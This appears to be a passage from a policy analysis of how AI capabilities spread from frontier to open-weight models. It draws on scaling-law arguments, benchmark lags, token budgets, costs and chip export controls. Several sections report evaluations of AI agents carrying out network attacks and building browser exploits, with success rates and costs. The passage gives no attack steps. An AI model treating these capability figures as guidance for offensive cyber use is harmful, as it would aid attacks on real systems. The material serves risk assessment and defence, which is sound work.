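After ten years, the leader spends about 340,000 times as much, but the difference in loss is less than 0.1. Yet on the assumption behind the last column, its model can do tasks seven times as long, and that ratio keeps growing. So the paper's equations allow the models' losses to converge while the gap in what they can do widens.

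### Small differences in loss and long tasks

Whether the two diverge depends on what causes errors on long tasks. Suppose both models also make mistakes that no amount of training compute removes. If these add the equivalent of 0.05 to each model's removable loss, the ratio of task lengths never exceeds about 2.5 and starts to fall after roughly eight years. Without such shared mistakes, the leader's advantage grows as long as it can keep raising its spending. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, a difference of about 0.04 percentage points per step was enough to explain a fivefold difference in task length between two frontier models, so very small differences can still matter.

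Gundlach and colleagues briefly consider long tasks by fitting an S-shaped curve that relates loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then calculate how often a model would correctly answer several questions in a row. The leader keeps its advantage for longer as the number of questions increases. But the fitted curve levels off at 80 per cent, so even the best possible model would get five in a row right only a third of the time. A curve with that limit can't represent agents that succeed on well over 99 per cent of steps, and those are the agents for which long tasks matter.

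Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For a 5 per cent chance of error, the observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss, which is 13 tokens when the gap is largest and 30 after ten years. They take the increase as a sign of convergence, but 30 tokens is very little compared with an agent run of several million.

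The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. When models were grouped by number of parameters instead of price, the gap looked constant or growing. Some of the narrowing may also be because scores cannot exceed 100%.

For people who only want to run models, the paper predicts faster convergence. It assumes a fixed price per token buys an effectively ninefold larger model each year, until the user can afford the best model. By its formula, the user gains on the frontier in effective compute only if prices at a given capability fall by more than about 2.2-fold a year. Most estimates of the decline are higher, but Zhu's is 1.7-fold. A fixed price per token also leaves out the number of tokens, which grows on long tasks.

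Gundlach and colleagues name two cases where the argument may fail. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach models things that human text doesn't contain, so loss on human text may no longer measure what matters. In a contest, a tiny advantage can decide who wins, as in a footrace. Both cases apply to cyber attacks by agents trained to reason.

### How far behind open-weight models are

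The lag between closed and open-weight models measures more directly how capabilities spread. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. For each day, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

This rule favours open-weight models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of the statistical resamples. If the rule instead requires its estimated score to be higher, the lag becomes six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI separately finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes about seven months.

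Two further problems suggest that the four-month figure is too low. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, outside providers may run open models badly, which would inflate the gap on private tests. Second, closed developers don't always release their best models.

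The index doesn't hold inference compute fixed either. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 at five settings, from no extended thinking to the maximum, but gives the model a single score. The four-month lag therefore doesn't correspond to any specific amount of inference compute.

In July 2026, AISI reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models by four and five months, respectively, on short cyber tasks, with five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. When AISI repeated the comparison with more tasks and 50 million tokens per task, each open model matched the same closed model as before. On The Last Ones, a long network attack with a limit of 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind and V4-Pro was more than seven months behind.

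A 20-fold larger budget left the lag on short tasks unchanged, but the lag was larger on a longer task. This is weak evidence against the idea that a larger budget widens the gap on every kind of task, because AISI gives no scores for the larger budget, and matching each model to its nearest equivalent would hide a small change. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026.

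The next open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, did better on the long task. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released less than three months before Kimi K3, had completed it in three of ten, and the best closed models in six or seven.

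Kimi K3 was about three months behind on this task when measured by whether a model can complete the attack at all, but it was further behind in reliability. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, it would need three or four runs to have the same chance of succeeding at least once as GPT-5.5 has in one run, and about eleven to match one run by a model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. One success in ten runs is also compatible with a true rate of 1 per cent or 40 per cent. More runs might not have helped on a benchmark of browser exploits. On none of its 41 tasks did Kimi K3 achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

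Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks as of October 2026, trailed by six to seven months. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, so a lag this long isn't confined to cybersecurity. AISI considers the lag important because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can use the same capability without safeguards.

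### Wider access and a higher frontier

Cheaper compute helps followers reach existing capabilities sooner, but it also helps the leaders advance further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance, so those who invest the most reach levels nobody had reached before.

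The paper illustrates this with three actors who spend different amounts. As efficiency improves, the largest investor is the first to reach a given capability. Further improvement lets the second-largest investor reach it too, but by then the largest investor has gone well beyond it.

The same reasoning gives a simple estimate for inference. If a task costs k times what someone can afford, and the price of doing it falls by a factor of f each year, the wait is

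years = ln(k)/ln(f)

A user with a hundredth of the budget a task requires must wait about 8.7 years to afford it if prices fall 1.7-fold a year, as Zhu estimates. The wait is 1.8 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, as Emberson and Roodman estimate, and 1.1 years if they fall 73-fold, Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate for the cost of running Artificial Analysis's index, which combines scores from several tests. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, which suggests the wait is short, at least for tasks that don't need long runs.

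Which effect matters more depends on the capability. If X is the ability to build a particular exploit, the harm depends mainly on how many people have that ability, and the leader's further progress doesn't undo the harm. If X matters because it gives an advantage over rivals, as it does between competing companies, followers gain little by reaching it after the leader has moved on. In cybersecurity, both the number of people with the capability and the leader's head start matter, because defenders can use the head start to find and repair weaknesses.

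### Chips for running models

A shortage of chips limits how many tasks an organisation can run more than which tasks it can do. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox browser security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. A few runs at those prices don't require a data centre, so restricting chip sales can't do much to stop a small group from using an open-weight model on a few valuable targets.

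Running agents across an economy is different because a shortage of chips and a weaker model compound each other. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and a tenth of its chips would have a model that needs about 25 times as many tokens for the same result. If the developer divides its training budget between model size and data in the usual way, the model has about a third of the parameters, so each task takes about eight times as much compute. With a tenth of the chips, the developer can do about one-eightieth as many tasks to the same standard. It can't reach that standard at all on tasks where its model's scores level off too low.

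The United States restricts exports of graphics processors, the chips that most developers use to train and run AI models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limiting total compute may not keep frontier capabilities from becoming widespread, and that governments might have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead. Their argument is about what can be done with a small budget, so export controls could still limit the scale on which a country uses advanced AI. Chips also affect how soon followers learn to use long runs, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write many solutions, which takes inference compute.

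Enforcement gets harder as more compute goes to inference. A large training run works best in a single data centre, whereas developers can spread inference over many. Ord points out that governments then learn less by watching the largest sites and have less influence over developers through power plant approvals. This affects controls on chip sales less, because they don't depend on where buyers install the chips. The measured lags don't separate the effect of export controls from differences in money, data or skill, so it remains unknown how much the controls have slowed followers.

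### Forecasts made at one budget

Forecasts of how capabilities spread usually start from a trend or a lag measured at one token budget. If that budget is small, the trend underestimates what the best models can do, as AISI says of its own limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's collection every time with the limit, and all six every time without it. If newer models gain most from larger budgets, as AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens suggests, a small budget also makes progress look slower than it is.

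A small token budget can make a follower's lag behind the leader look shorter or longer than it is. The lag looks too short if the budget cuts off long tasks that only the leader could finish, and too long if the follower would have succeeded with more tokens, particularly when those tokens are cheap.

A low limit can also make a model seem unable to use more compute. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculates what completed runs by security agents would have scored under lower spending limits. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, lowering the limit barely changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's score. But that model's runs already had a low limit, so there was little later work to cut off, and the paper warns against concluding that the model can't use more compute. On a set of defensive tasks, higher spending didn't meaningfully improve results, so forecasts about attackers may not hold for defenders.

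The figures The Decoder reports show how much the token budget can change a forecast. In the Lyptus study, open-weight models trailed closed models by 5.7 months. Horizons also took 5.7 months to double, so those of open-weight models should be about half as long. The table shows how long it would take an open-weight model to reach 10.5 hours, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon with 10 million tokens, if open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did.

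| Tokens per task, open-weight model | Estimated horizon now | Wait until it reaches 10.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.6 hours | 16 months |
| 10 million | 5.3 hours | 6 months |
| 25 million | 10.5 hours | None |

The middle row is the usual forecast, which compares both models at the same budget. A user who can pay for 25 million tokens would already have the capability, while one limited to 2 million would wait more than a year. The last row is the least certain because it assumes that open-weight models keep improving as the budget rises to 25 million tokens. If they level off earlier, spending beyond that point won't shorten the wait, and even the best-funded users will need a better open-weight model.
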